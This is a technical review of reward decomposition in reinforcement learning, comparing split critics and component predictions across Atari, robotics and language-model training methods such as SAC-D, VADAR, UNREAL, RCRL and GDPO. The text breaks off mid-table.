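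Replaying actions works only because the ghosts do the same thing every time. *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment*, also published in 2017, shows how much an agent can gain from this. It tests the Brute, an algorithm that remembers the best sequence of actions found so far and repeats it with occasional random changes. In Asterix, the Brute scored 6,909 and a deep Q-network scored 3,501. The researchers then added "sticky actions", where the emulator has a 25% chance at each step of repeating the agent's previous action instead of carrying out the new one. The Brute's score fell to 308, while the deep Q-network's fell only to 3,123. Random delays and human starts don't prevent this kind of replay, because the game is still deterministic after the first state.

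HRA's memory head would probably fail under sticky actions for the same reason, since a recorded sequence is useless once a single move goes wrong. Van Seijen and colleagues present the experiment as a way to exploit the fixed start and say that the head does not generalise. Microsoft was less careful. Its announcement credits the technique, near the top, with the maximum score and mentions the memory only in the results. One NIPS reviewer called the head a hack and thought it could be added to any agent. Another suspected it explained almost all the gains, but HRA scored the 25,304 in the score table without it.

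HRA's main scores probably depend much less on memorisation. Its tables contain no record of past moves, and the random-start score is only 6% below the fixed-start score. Testing with sticky actions would still be stricter.

### What general-purpose agents have scored since

*Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) introduced MuZero, an agent that learns a model to predict rewards, values and good moves, and uses it to search several steps ahead before each action. It learns from the screen and the composite reward, with no object positions, mazes or reward components. In Ms. Pac-Man, it scored 243,401 after the usual random delays and 230,650 from human starts, about ten times HRA's scores. But it trained on 20 billion frames, more than 130 times as many as HRA.

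To see where the gain came from, the same researchers trained MuZero's network on Ms. Pac-Man with ordinary Q-learning and no search. The new agent learned more slowly, ended with a much lower score and did no better than R2D2, an earlier Q-learning agent that had scored 42,282 after 37.5 billion frames. They suspect that search gives a stronger learning signal than Q-learning's targets. *Agent57* (March 2020) reported 63,994, also without splitting the game's score by object. So a large network can learn to play this game very well from a single reward number, at least with enough experience.

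A fairer comparison with HRA uses a similar amount of training. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023) reports scores for several agents at 200 million frames with sticky actions, including its own agent, Dreamer. Dreamer learns a model of the game and trains a policy on imagined play, using the same settings for every task in the paper. *Beyond The Rainbow* (2024) describes an agent that trains on a desktop PC and combines many improvements to the deep Q-network. It reports the highest scores during training, which tends to overstate performance.

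| Agent | Reported | Training frames | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| MuZero | 2023 | 200 million | 51,310 |
| HRA, fixed start | 2017 | about 150 million | 25,304 |
| Dreamer | 2023 | 200 million | 24,079 |
| Beyond The Rainbow | 2024 | 200 million | 13,200 |
| PPO | 2023 | 200 million | 7,041 |
| Rainbow | 2024 | 200 million | 3,989 |
| Deep Q-network | 2024 | 200 million | 3,431 |

MuZero's 51,310 is far below its 2019 score, but we can't say how much of the difference is due to fewer frames and how much to sticky actions. *Online and Offline Reinforcement Learning by Planning with a Learned Model* (2021) notes that the original MuZero trained without sticky actions.

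HRA's score is still high for an agent with so little training and no neural network, and several general-purpose agents score lower after training on more frames. But Dreamer got nearly the same score from the screen and the composite reward, in a version of the game that is harder to memorise, and MuZero scored twice as high. In 2017, HRA outperformed the learning agents of that time, but agents trained without separate reward components have since caught up.

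## Does a critic with one output per reward component learn better than an ordinary critic?

HRA could compare all nine actions in Ms. Pac-Man, but a robot that can apply any torque within a range to each of its joints has infinitely many possible actions. Actor-critic agents avoid comparing every action by training two kinds of network. The critic estimates the Q-value of a state and action, and the actor, which is the agent's policy, chooses the action. Training makes the critic more accurate and changes the actor so that it chooses actions with higher estimated Q-values.

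### The recipe for actor-critic agents

MacGlashan and colleagues give a recipe for splitting the reward in a broad class of these agents:

1. Give the critic one output for each reward component instead of a single output.
2. Train each output with the original algorithm's update, using that component's reward in place of the composite reward.
3. When improving the actor, take the weighted sum of the outputs and continue as the original algorithm would.

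The target for component $i$ is $r_i + \gamma Q_i(s',a')$, where $a'$ is an action the current policy picks in the next state $s'$. All components use the same $a'$, so they evaluate the same policy, and the attractors of local bootstrapping can't arise. With a table or shared linear features, the total would match the ordinary critic's after every update. Any difference in learning must come from the neural network or from other details of the algorithm.

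MacGlashan and colleagues applied the recipe to soft actor-critic (SAC), a popular algorithm for continuous actions, and called the result SAC-D. SAC gives the agent a bonus for entropy, which means for keeping its policy random, so that it doesn't settle on one behavior too early. It also trains two critics and uses the lower of their two estimates. Its target is

$$y = r + \gamma\Big[\min_{j \in \{1,2\}} Q^{(j)}(s',a') - \alpha \log \pi(a' \mid s')\Big]$$

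The term $-\log \pi(a' \mid s')$ is larger for actions the policy rarely picks, and $\alpha$ sets the size of this bonus. SAC-D treats $-\gamma\alpha \log \pi(a' \mid s')$ as one more reward component with its own output. The published algorithm omits the minus sign, so it matches SAC's target only if this component has a weight of −1.

### Why the minimum must apply to the total

SAC uses the lower estimate because the actor looks for actions with high values and so tends to find those that the critic overestimates. A direct application of the recipe takes the minimum separately for each component. MacGlashan and colleagues call this version SAC-D-Naive. With nonnegative weights, its total can never be higher than the one SAC would use:

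$$\sum_i w_i \min_j Q_i^{(j)} \;\le\; \min_j \sum_i w_i\, Q_i^{(j)}$$

This is the reverse of the problem with local bootstrapping, where a separate maximum for each component made the total too high. Take the delivery robot with two steps of its trip left, when the true values are 9 for delivery and −1.9 for energy. Suppose the two critics give these estimates:

| | Delivery | Energy | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
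| Critic 1 | 9.5 | −2.4 | 7.1 |
| Critic 2 | 8.6 | −1.7 | 6.9 |
| Minimum of each component | 8.6 | −2.4 | 6.2 |
| Critic with the lower total | 8.6 | −1.7 | 6.9 |

Both critics' totals are close to the true total of 7.1, but taking the minimum separately for each component combines the low estimate from each critic, so the resulting total is too low. Bootstrapping then passes this low value back to earlier states.

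The error grows with the number of components. If all the estimates had independent, normally distributed errors with standard deviation $\sigma$, the lower of two estimates would be about $0.56\sigma$ too low on average. Lunar Lander has nine reward components and the entropy bonus, ten estimates in all, so taking the minimum separately for each would make the total about $5.6\sigma$ too low. Choosing the critic with the lower total would make it only about $1.8\sigma$ too low, because the ten errors partly cancel.

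SAC-D therefore takes all the component values from the critic with the lower total. The actor maximises only the total, so only the total needs protection from overestimation.

### When the components' gradients conflict

The outputs share the critic's earlier layers, and each component's error has its own gradient, the direction to change the shared parameters to reduce that error. SAC-D updates these parameters using the average of the gradients. If one gradient is much larger than the others and points the opposite way, this update makes the other components' estimates worse.

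Conflict-Averse Gradient descent (CAGrad), which Bo Liu and colleagues introduced in 2021 for agents that learn several tasks at once, adjusts the average. Let $g_i$ be the gradient for component $i$ and $g_0$ the average. CAGrad looks for the direction $d$ that does the most for whichever component benefits least, without moving too far from the average:

$$\max_d \min_i\; g_i \cdot d \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|d - g_0\| \le c\,\|g_0\|$$

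MacGlashan and colleagues set $c$ to 0.5. Suppose there are only two shared parameters, with a delivery gradient of (1, 0.5) and an energy gradient of (−3, 2). For a small step, each component's error falls in proportion to the numbers below.

| Direction | Delivery | Energy |
|---|---|---|
| Average, (−1, 1.25) | −0.38 | 5.50 |
| CAGrad, (−0.28, 1.61) | 0.52 | 4.07 |

The average would increase the delivery error, while CAGrad reduces both errors, though it reduces the energy error by less than the average would. In the two tasks where MacGlashan and colleagues examined CAGrad's behavior, it tended to give less weight to components with larger errors, so no component dominated the shared layers.

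CAGrad slows training considerably, because the agent has to solve a small optimisation problem at every training step. On one task, SAC made 174 training steps per second, SAC-D made 142 and SAC-D with CAGrad made 26.

### Eight control tasks

MacGlashan and colleagues compared SAC with three versions that split the critic by reward component. The tasks were Lunar Lander, two versions of Bipedal Walker, and five simulated robots (Hopper, Half Cheetah, Walker2d, Ant and Humanoid). They trained each agent ten times on each task with SAC's published settings. Every agent had the same composite reward, so comparing SAC with SAC-D comes close to isolating the effect of the split. They tested each final policy for ten episodes and divided the scores by SAC's average on the same task.

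SAC-D-Naive did significantly worse than SAC overall. With the corrected minimum, SAC-D was similar to SAC or slightly worse on every task except Ant, where it was much worse. Adding CAGrad put SAC-D slightly ahead of SAC overall, though its scores varied more.

The only large gain was in Bipedal Walker Hardcore, where a two-legged robot has to get past obstacles such as pits, and only the version with CAGrad achieved it. The training setup might have explained this gain, because one machine collected experience while another updated the networks, so an agent with slower updates may have collected more experience per update. MacGlashan and colleagues repeated the comparison with exactly one update per environment step, and the split agent still outperformed SAC after a million updates. They suggest that predicting the components may have improved the shared layers, but they make no strong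 claims about when to expect such gains.

**The failure in Ant.** Ant is a four-legged robot, and even an untrained policy rarely ends an episode by failing. The critic therefore had few early endings to train on, and each one produced a very large error because all the future rewards and costs it had predicted disappeared at once.

Splitting the reward makes such errors larger. Suppose the critic predicts 300 for forward progress, 100 for staying healthy and −250 for control costs, and the episode then ends, so every target is close to 0. An ordinary critic that predicts the total, 150, has a squared error of 22,500. The split critic's squared errors are 90,000, 10,000 and 62,500, and their average is more than twice the ordinary critic's error because the positive and negative predictions no longer cancel.

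MacGlashan and colleagues tested this explanation by removing early endings from the task. Both agents improved, the split critic's errors shrank, and the gap between the agents became much smaller. CAGrad also fixed the problem in the original task, probably by limiting the influence of the rare large errors.

### Task and grasp values on real robots

Image noise and limited training time make learning harder on real robots than in these simulations. *Efficient Real-World Online Reinforcement Learning for Robot Manipulation* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes HARC, an agent that learns to move objects from camera images. One actor moves the arm and another opens or closes the gripper. Both learn from a shared critic with one head for completing the task and one for grasping.

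The task reward arrives only when the robot succeeds. The grasp reward depends on a potential $\Phi(s)$ between 0 and 1, which measures how firmly the gripper is holding something from its torque or width:

$$r_{\text{grasp}} = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s) + P$$

Here $P$ is a penalty for switching the gripper. Li and colleagues compared HARC with HIL-SERL, an earlier system that also lets a human take over during training. They gave both systems the same training time and placed the objects over a much larger area than earlier work had used. Each success rate below comes from 20 test episodes.

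| Task | HIL-SERL | HARC |
|---|---|---|
| Tennis ball, real robot | 60% | 80% |
| Banana, real robot | 60% | 90% |
| Metal pot, real robot | 0% | 55% |
| Two blocks, simulated humanoid | 25% | 95% |

HARC also needed less help from the human operator on every task. The gap for the tennis ball is only four episodes out of 20, which could easily be chance, but the gaps for the pot and the blocks are too large for that.

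These results don't isolate the effect of giving the critic one output per reward component, because HARC and HIL-SERL also differ in other ways. HIL-SERL trains its gripper with a separate Q-network, while HARC uses a new kind of gripper policy and a critic that evaluates both actors' actions together. The grasp reward is also part of HARC's design. Li and colleagues don't test a critic with a single output trained on the sum of the two rewards.

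That comparison matters because of a known property of rewards built from a potential. If the potential is 0 when the episode ends, the intermediate terms cancel:

$$\sum_t \gamma^t \big[\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\big] = -\Phi(s_0)$$

Apart from the switching penalty, the true grasp value is therefore the same for every action, so a perfectly accurate grasp head would help only with deciding when to switch the gripper. The reward can still guide the agent early in training, while the head's predictions are inaccurate and a successful grasp looks better than expected, but an ordinary critic trained on the summed reward would get the same guidance.

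Li and colleagues claim that splitting the reward helps most when the difficulty is in estimating values rather than in learning a good representation of the images. In their pot task, the HIL-SERL pipeline with the same image encoder learned in simulation, even with noise added to the images, but was unstable on the real robot, where the critic's gradients were much larger. They conclude that the critic was the weak point. The claim is plausible, but the evidence is weak because poor image features could also explain the large gradients. Real images differ from simulated ones in more ways than added noise, and Li and colleagues say themselves that the noise reaches the critic through the encoder.

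HARC also takes the minimum over its two critics separately for each head, which MacGlashan and colleagues found harmful. Because HARC has only two heads, the resulting underestimate is probably small.

### One value per subgoal

In many tasks the only reward comes at the end, so there are no components to separate. An engineer can create some by rewarding intermediate steps. *Locally-Guided Actor-Critic* (Serris, Doncieux and Sigaud, 2026) does this for agents that learn to reach any chosen location. During training, a planner lists intermediate goals on the way to the final one, and the agent gets a reward of 1 the first time it reaches each. The actor receives only the final goal, so it doesn't need the planner after training.

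The number of goals varies, so a fixed set of outputs would not work. Their method, LG-AC, has a critic with a single output that takes one intermediate goal $g$ as an extra input. The actor maximises the sum over the plan:

$$\sum_{g \,\in\, \text{plan}} Q(s, a, g, g_{\text{final}})$$

The critic also needs the final goal, because the policy's future actions depend on it. Splitting the value by goal makes it easier to reuse failed attempts. If the agent was heading for one place and reached another, it can store the attempt as a success at reaching the second.

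Serris and colleagues compared LG-AC with four other methods in five environments, with 30 training runs each. The most informative comparison is with an agent that gets the planner's information through a single reward. This agent gains a point for each intermediate goal removed from its remaining plan and loses a point for each one added. Both methods did very well in two simple mazes. The single-reward agent was slightly ahead with a one-legged and a two-legged robot, and LG-AC was clearly ahead in a maze with a four-legged robot. LG-AC had the best average across all five environments.

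LG-AC trains on every goal in the plan at each update, so a batch of 256 gives it two to five times that many targets. To check whether this explained the results, Serris and colleagues gave the other methods larger batches. In the four-legged maze, the single-reward agent's success rate fell from 49% with a batch of 256 to 23% with a batch of 1,024, so the amount of data per update is unlikely to explain LG-AC's lead there. But LG-AC and the single-reward agent also differ in their rewards and in how they reuse failed attempts, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the split.

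The critic's performance depends on which values it is trained on. When Serris and colleagues trained it on places the agent reached later in the same attempt instead of the planned goals, it learned in only one environment. The actor was then maximising a sum of values that the critic had rarely learned to predict.

### VADAR

*VADAR* (Saxena, Goel and colleagues, 2026) uses subgoals for longer robot tasks, such as putting a kettle and a mug on a tray and closing the cabinet. For each subgoal, the agent gets −1 at every step until the subgoal is complete and 5 at every step afterwards. The critic learns the value of every subgoal from every step of experience, and the actor maximises a weighted sum of these values. As in LG-AC, the actor needs no subgoals after training.

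The weights depend on what the robot has already done. In the best version, the current subgoal and the completed ones have a weight of 0 and all later ones have a weight of 1. While the robot is trying to grasp the kettle, the actor maximises the values of getting it onto the tray and everything after that. The robot still has to grasp the kettle to reach those later subgoals, but the actor gains nothing from a grasp that makes the next step harder. Agents that maximised only the value of the current subgoal often put the kettle where it blocked the mug. Training the critic on all subgoals didn't help when the actor still maximised only the current one.

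**A critic that ranks actions.** To measure the critic separately from the actor, Saxena and colleagues trained a policy to imitate demonstrations and then froze it. At each decision, the policy proposed four sequences of actions and the critic chose one. They compared a VADAR critic with one trained only on completion of the whole task, using the same demonstrations and practice runs from the same frozen policy. These are the success rates after the longest training:

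| Task | No critic | Final reward only | VADAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arrange tea | 23% | 23% | 55% |
| Put pan and sponge in sink | 22% | 28% | 28% |
| Assemble stand and hang tool | 32% | 44% | 77% |

The VADAR critic was much better at choosing actions in two of the three tasks, but it had also learned from subgoal rewards that the other critic never received. The experiment therefore shows that extra information about progress helps, but it doesn't show whether keeping that information in separate components helps.

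Saxena and colleagues also trained an ordinary critic on the combined subgoal rewards. It failed to learn the harder kitchen tasks and learned more slowly elsewhere. This comparison is better evidence for giving the critic separate outputs, but the two critics may not estimate the same quantity, because VADAR's weights change whenever the robot completes a subgoal.

Their cleanest test uses a simulated task in which the agent pushes a T-shaped block to a target without touching an obstacle. One reward is for covering the target, and the other is a penalty, multiplied by a fixed weight, for getting close to the obstacle. The test compares two SAC agents with the same network sizes, demonstrations and reward signals. One agent's critic has an output for each reward, and the other's has a single output trained on the sum.

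With penalty weights of 0.1 and 1, the two agents had similar success rates, although the split agent trained more steadily. With a weight of 5, the ordinary agent's success rate fell almost to 0, while the split agent's fell only moderately. With a weight of 10, the split agent still made some progress. Saxena and colleagues suggest that the split agent handles large weights better because the weight changes the ordinary critic's target but not the targets of the separate outputs.

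Three details complicate this explanation:

- Only the split agent limits the task value, to a maximum of 15. The ordinary critic has no limit, so a completed task, which pays 5 at every remaining step, can be worth several hundred. The two agents therefore trade success against safety differently even when the penalty weight is the same.
- VADAR's version of SAC adds the full entropy bonus to every output, so the total counts it more than once. SAC-D avoids this by giving the bonus its own output.
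- The success rate isn't the quantity that either agent maximises, and a larger penalty weight gives both agents more reason to keep well away from the obstacle.

### Where the gains appeared

The gains were largest in long tasks with rare rewards. VADAR's biggest lead was in the kitchen tasks, where an episode can last 1,200 steps. Only VADAR learned to load the dishwasher reliably, although several other methods also had access to the subgoals. In a drawer task limited to 100 steps, it did about as well as the methods that gave the critic only the current subgoal. The LG-AC experiments showed a similar pattern. Ordinary SAC, without any intermediate goals, usually succeeded in an environment where the agent could reach the farthest goal in about 40 steps. It failed to reach the farthest goals in the other four environments, where they were more than 100 steps away.

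VADAR's advantage also depended on the algorithm used to train the actor. On two shorter assembly and transport tasks, Saxena and colleagues found that VADAR learned faster than its competitors when combined with a weaker algorithm. With a stronger one, it did about as well as the methods that used one subgoal at a time. Some of VADAR's gains remained even when the actor maximised only the final subgoal's value, so part of the benefit may come from better shared layers.

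The split brought little or no gain when the ordinary critic already received informative rewards at every step, as in most of MacGlashan and colleagues' tasks. In those tasks it could also do harm, through separate minimums or a few very large errors in the shared layers. Their experiments are the best evidence on splitting a reward that the agent already has, and they suggest that the split gives about the same performance with slower training. In the long tasks, the evidence mostly concerns rewards that engineers added, and the results of the single-reward agent in the LG-AC experiments show that such rewards can sometimes work just as well without the split.

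## Does predicting the components help if the agent does not act on the predictions?

MacGlashan and colleagues suggested that their split critic did better in Bipedal Walker Hardcore because predicting the components improved its shared layers. If so, an agent might get the same benefit without adding up the component values. It could learn them as an auxiliary task, an extra prediction that trains the shared layers, and choose actions using an ordinary Q-value for the composite reward.

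Some algorithms use the component values only to compute their sum. *Orchestrated Value Mapping for Reinforcement Learning* (Fatemi and Tavakoli, 2022) describes agents that learn values on a transformed scale, such as a logarithmic one. A logarithm can't take negative numbers, so the agent puts positive and negative rewards into separate channels and recombines them to choose an action. The paper says that a channel's value means nothing by itself. This is too strong for global bootstrapping without the transformation, where Juozapaitis and colleagues proved that each component value ends up correct.

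When predicting the components is only an auxiliary task, the agent never acts on the sum of the predictions, so even overestimated values from local bootstrapping would not create attractors. The task can still do harm, but only by making the shared layers worse for the main task.

### General value functions

An auxiliary prediction doesn't have to be about reward at all. Sutton, Modayil and colleagues (2011), in *Horde*, defined a general value function, which applies the idea of a Q-value to any signal. Its three main ingredients are a signal $c$, a discount $\gamma$ that may depend on the state, and a policy $\pi$:

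$$q(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\big[\, c_{t+1} + \gamma_{t+1}\, c_{t+2} + \gamma_{t+1}\gamma_{t+2}\, c_{t+3} + \dots \,\big]$$

A prediction ends at any state where the discount is 0. If the signal is a reward component and the discount and policy are the agent's own, the result is a component value, such as the −2.71 for the delivery robot's energy. If the signal is 1 at every step and the discount is 1 until the robot reaches the customer, the result is 3, the number of steps in the trip.

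Sutton and colleagues also include a fourth ingredient, a final reward given when the prediction ends. With it, a robot can learn to predict what its light sensor will read if it follows a wall to the end. The signal is 0 along the way, and the final reward is the sensor reading.

Horde is a collection of small learners, called demons, that each learn one general value function from whatever the robot is doing. Some demons predict a signal under a given policy, and others learn a policy that maximises their signal. White, Modayil and Sutton (2012) report in *Scaling Life-long Off-policy Learning* that a mobile robot learned thousands of such predictions in real time.

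The demons were meant to build knowledge about the world, not to help the robot with one particular task. Each had its own weights on a fixed set of features, so its learning could not improve the features that the others used. The Ms. Pac-Man agent, by contrast, used its location predictors to choose its moves.

### UNREAL

In *Reinforcement Learning with Unsupervised Auxiliary Tasks*, Jaderberg, Mnih and colleagues (2016) used extra predictions to train shared layers. They added three auxiliary tasks to A3C and called the new agent UNREAL.

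- **Pixel control.** The researchers divided the middle of the screen into a 20 × 20 grid. For each cell, the agent learns Q-values for changing that cell's pixels as much as possible. It never follows the resulting 400 policies.
- **Reward prediction.** The agent looks at three consecutive frames and predicts whether the next reward will be positive, negative or zero.
- **Value replay.** The agent trains its ordinary value estimate again on its last 2,000 steps of experience.

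Training minimises a weighted sum of all the errors:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{A3C}} + \lambda_{\text{VR}}\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{VR}} + \lambda_{\text{PC}} \sum_{c} \mathcal{L}_Q^{(c)} + \lambda_{\text{RP}}\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{RP}}$$

VR, PC and RP stand for the three tasks, and $c$ indexes the cells of the grid. The $\lambda$ weights control how strongly each task affects the shared layers. They are not utility weights, because the agent doesn't use the auxiliary values to choose actions.

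This separation let the researchers oversample rewards, which are rare in many games, so that half of the training examples for reward prediction contained one. Doing the same for the agent's value estimate would have biased it, but the reward predictor is used only to shape features.

Jaderberg and colleagues tested UNREAL on 13 levels of Labyrinth, a 3D game with mazes, fruit to collect and opponents to tag. The mean score rose from 54% of an expert human's with plain A3C to 87% with UNREAL, and the median rose from 45% to 92%. Only the median more than doubled, although they write that the mean did. UNREAL also reached A3C's best score in about a tenth of the steps, and each auxiliary task helped on its own.

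On three maze levels, an A3C agent with the auxiliary task of reproducing the screen image improved faster at first but finished with lower scores than plain A3C. Predicting how the pixels would change worked better, and learning to control the changes worked best. Jaderberg and colleagues suspect that reproducing the image makes the network focus too much on parts of the image that don't matter for the task.

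On 57 Atari games, UNREAL averaged 880% of the human score, with a median of 250%. Van Seijen and colleagues called the gain on Atari "minimal" and concluded that ordinary networks already learn good enough features for these games. They designed their own split agent for games where the value is hard to learn even with good features. If they are right, component predictions that only shape features would add little in games with hard-to-learn values, and an agent would have to act on the predictions to benefit.

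UNREAL doesn't test component predictions directly, because pixel changes are not part of the game's reward and the reward predictor learns from the composite reward. The results show that extra predictions can help a network that has to learn visual features in a 3D world with few rewards. *Temporally Extended Auxiliary Tasks* (2020) notes that auxiliary tasks have also hindered learning and that researchers don't yet understand well which ones help.

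### What extra predictions do to the features

Lyle and Rowland (2021), in *On The Effect of Auxiliary Tasks on Representation Dynamics*, calculated how auxiliary predictions change the features of a simplified network. The network computes $K$ features for each state, and each head predicts a value as a weighted sum of them. To simplify the mathematics, they kept the heads' random starting weights fixed, updated every state at once and let the number of heads grow without limit.

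Suppose first that every head predicts the agent's ordinary value $V$. Feature $k$ then converges to

$$\phi_k(s) = \varepsilon_k\, V(s)$$

where $\varepsilon_k$ is a random number. All the features end up as multiples of the same function. If the agent hasn't found any reward yet, $V$ is 0 everywhere, so the features shrink to 0 and the network can no longer tell states apart.

Giving each head its own random signal to predict prevents this collapse, because the signals are not 0 even when the reward is. Heads for several policies or several discounts don't help in the same way, because in the limit they act like a single task with the average policy or the average discount, unless the heads' starting weights keep the tasks distinct.

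Lyle and Rowland don't discuss reward components, but the same calculation works for them. If $n$ components have equal numbers of heads, the features converge to

$$\phi_k(s) = \frac{1}{\sqrt{n}} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \varepsilon_{ki}\, V_i(s)$$

where $V_i$ is the value of component $i$. For the delivery robot, the total value at the three points of the route is 5.39, 7.1 and 9. With ordinary heads, every feature is a multiple of those three numbers. With component heads, the features mix the delivery values (8.1, 9, 10) with the energy values (−2.71, −1.9, −1), so a head can represent any weighted sum of the two.

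When the weights are fixed, the agent needs only one weighted sum of the component values, and features that are multiples of the total value can already represent it. The richer features learned by predicting the components could still help earlier in learning, while the policy and its value keep changing. Component heads can't do much about rare rewards, though. If a component arrives often, the composite reward normally does too, and if no component has arrived yet, the features collapse just as they do with ordinary heads.

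Lyle and Rowland also calculated the features that suited one policy on a small chain of states and measured how closely those features could represent the values of later policies. Features based on random signals generally carried over better than those from ordinary value learning. But when they added the current value as a feature, the value-learning features were better for the next policy. An agent that improves its policy step by step may therefore already have suitable features without an auxiliary task.

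They then added auxiliary heads to a deep Q-network and tested it on five Atari games, plus a version of Pong in which the agent never sees a negative reward. Random signals generally worked well where rewards were rare, notably in Montezuma's Revenge. They also helped in games with frequent rewards, which surprised the researchers, although learning was unstable in Seaquest. The test is small, and the theory is only a rough guide to real networks. When Lyle and Rowland let the heads' weights learn too, the features learned in a small grid world did not develop as the theory predicts.

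### Successor features

Component values have a clearer use when the weights change. Barreto, Dabney and colleagues (2016), in *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*, consider a family of tasks in the same environment that differ only in their rewards. They write the reward as a weighted sum of features, $r = \sum_i w_i \phi_i$, and define the successor features of a policy as the expected discounted sum of each feature:

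$$\psi_i^\pi(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t \phi_{i,t}\Big], \qquad Q^\pi(s,a) = \sum_i w_i\, \psi_i^\pi(s,a)$$

If the features are the reward components, then $\psi_i^\pi$ is the component value $Q_i^\pi$, and the second equation is the sum of component values proved at the start. So a critic with one output per reward component, trained on the agent's own policy, learns successor features.

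Barreto and colleagues use them to reuse old policies. Suppose the agent has stored the component values of several policies $\pi_1, \pi_2, \dots$ and then receives new weights. It can evaluate each old policy immediately, and take the action

$$\arg\max_a \max_j \sum_i w_i\, Q_i^{\pi_j}(s,a)$$

Generalised policy improvement takes, in each state, the action with the highest value under any stored policy. If the stored values are exact, the resulting policy is provably at least as good as every stored policy. If they are wrong by up to $\epsilon$, it can fall short of the best stored policy by at most $2\epsilon/(1-\gamma)$, or $20\epsilon$ at a discount of 0.9.

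Suppose the delivery robot has also learned a slower route that takes four steps and costs 0.6 units of energy per step.

| Policy | Delivery | Energy | Total, energy weight 1 | Total, energy weight 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast route | 8.1 | −2.71 | 5.39 | −0.03 |
| Slow route | 7.29 | −2.06 | 5.23 | 1.10 |
| Stay parked | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If the weight on energy triples, the robot can switch to the slow route without further learning. If the weight stays at 1, the robot never uses the slow route's values.

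In ordinary learning with fixed weights, each new policy is at least as good as the previous one in every state, so the agent can discard the old ones. Barreto and colleagues say that their result is "not of much use" in this case. An agent that evaluates many policies in parallel is an exception, because it can combine their strengths. Otherwise, the component values of a single policy only yield the Q-value that an ordinary critic learns directly.

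### Training under several weightings

Even when only one set of weights matters, an agent can use the components to create extra training targets. Nauman, Cygan and Abbeel (2026), in *Reward-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, tested whether this helps. Their method, RCRL, works as follows:

1. The agent acts to maximise the real composite reward and stores the reward components of every step.
2. For each stored step in a training batch, it keeps the real weights half the time. Otherwise it multiplies each weight by a random factor between 0.25 and 4.
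3. It calculates the composite reward for the chosen weights, then updates the actor and the critic, both of which receive the weights as an extra input.

Adding RCRL to SimbaV2, a strong actor-critic agent, raised both its final score and its average score during training by about 10% under the real weights. This test covered 23 simulated control tasks with 10 training runs each. On nine tasks with image inputs, RCRL raised another agent's final score by 10% and its average score during training by 17%. Each agent collected the same amount of experience with and without RCRL, and updates took only about 10% longer.

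So training under other weights can help with the weights that matter. But RCRL also tries to learn a better policy for each new set of weights, which is more than predicting the components of one policy. The method even works when the composite reward is a product of components, as in some of these tasks, even though the component values then don't add up to the total value. In that case it changes the exponents instead of the weights.

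The extra weightings helped a critic with 2.5 million parameters but not a small one with 0.3 million. The agent also needed the weights for each update as input, and performance fell considerably without this input. It made little difference whether the agent received the weights as a vector, as a learned code or through separate heads.

Nauman and colleagues also replaced the random weights with the rewards of other tasks for the same robot, such as walking or standing for a robot that is learning to run. They removed one reward at a time on eight humanoid tasks. Including a reward improved learning by 2% on average, but the effect ranged from −5% to 10%. Rewards tended to help more when they were less similar to the real reward (correlation of −0.41 with similarity) and when their gradients conflicted with its gradients more often (correlation of 0.51 with conflict frequency).

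This is surprising, because MacGlashan and colleagues got their best results by reducing conflicts between gradients. One possible explanation is that SimbaV2 rescales the rewards separately for each weighting, so none of them dominates the shared layers. The correlations don't show that conflict itself is useful, since a reward that conflicts more may carry more new information.

The researchers also compared RCRL with universal successor features, which extend Barreto and colleagues' method by taking the weights as an input. The table shows average training scores under the real reward after 500,000 steps of experience.

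| | Walker | Dog | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimbaV2 | 790 | 420 | 99 |
| SimbaV2 with RCRL | 828 | 441 | 154 |
| Universal successor features | 635 | 48 | 3 |

The successor-feature agent did much worse than plain SimbaV2, but this is weak evidence against predicting components. The agent also differed in collecting its experience under many different reward weights, while SimbaV2 and RCRL spent all their steps on the real task. When Nauman and colleagues let RCRL explore under other weights, its scores under the real reward fell but stayed slightly above SimbaV2's.

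A direct test of auxiliary component predictions would need three agents with the same network and composite reward. The first would have an ordinary critic, the second would add component heads that don't influence its actions, and the third would act on the sum of its component heads. Any advantage of the second over the first would have to come from better shared layers, and any further advantage of the third would have to come from acting on the summed heads. MacGlashan and colleagues, Jaderberg and colleagues, and Nauman and colleagues didn't include the second agent, so it remains open whether the Bipedal Walker gain came from better features.

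## Does it help to keep reward scores separate when training language models?

The agents discussed so far learned a value for each state and action, or for each place in a maze, but language models often train without value estimates. The model writes several answers to one prompt, a program or another model scores each answer, and training raises the probability of the answers that score above the group's average. Developers often use several scores, such as one for a correct result, one for the required format and one for staying under a length limit. Each score is a reward component, and developers usually add them up, so the utility is linear and known.

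The reward scores arrive only when the answer is finished. Training doesn't bootstrap from estimates of later rewards, so there is no need to choose which next action to assume for each component. The remaining choice is whether to add the scores before or after rescaling them.

*Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training* (Wu et al., 2023) used separate reward models for different kinds of error, such as irrelevant or false statements, and rewarded individual passages. Passage-level rewards indicate where in the text the model went wrong, which a single score for the whole answer cannot do. The scores discussed below all apply to whole answers.

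### Adding before or after rescaling

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which researchers at DeepSeek introduced in 2024, adds first. If answer $j$ gets score $r_{k,j}$ on component $k$, its advantage is

$$A_j = \frac{r_j - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}, \qquad r_j = \sum_k w_k\, r_{k,j}$$

where the mean and standard deviation run over the group of answers to the same prompt. The update pushes up the probability of every token in an answer with a positive advantage and pushes down the others, in proportion to the advantage. A clipping rule limits how far one update can go.

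Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, propose rescaling first. Their method, which they developed at NVIDIA, normalises each score within the group and then adds:

$$A_j = \sum_k w_k\, \frac{r_{k,j} - \text{mean}(r_k)}{\text{std}(r_k)}$$

A second step normalises these sums over the batch of prompts. The advantages in each group already average 0, so this step only divides them all by the same number. It keeps the updates from growing as developers add scores. Some training runs failed to converge without it.

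Suppose four answers get scores for correctness and format of (1, 0), (0, 1), (0, 1) and (0, 0), with equal weights.

| Answer | Scores | Added first | Normalised first (before the batch step) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | 0.577 | 1.732 − 1 = 0.732 |
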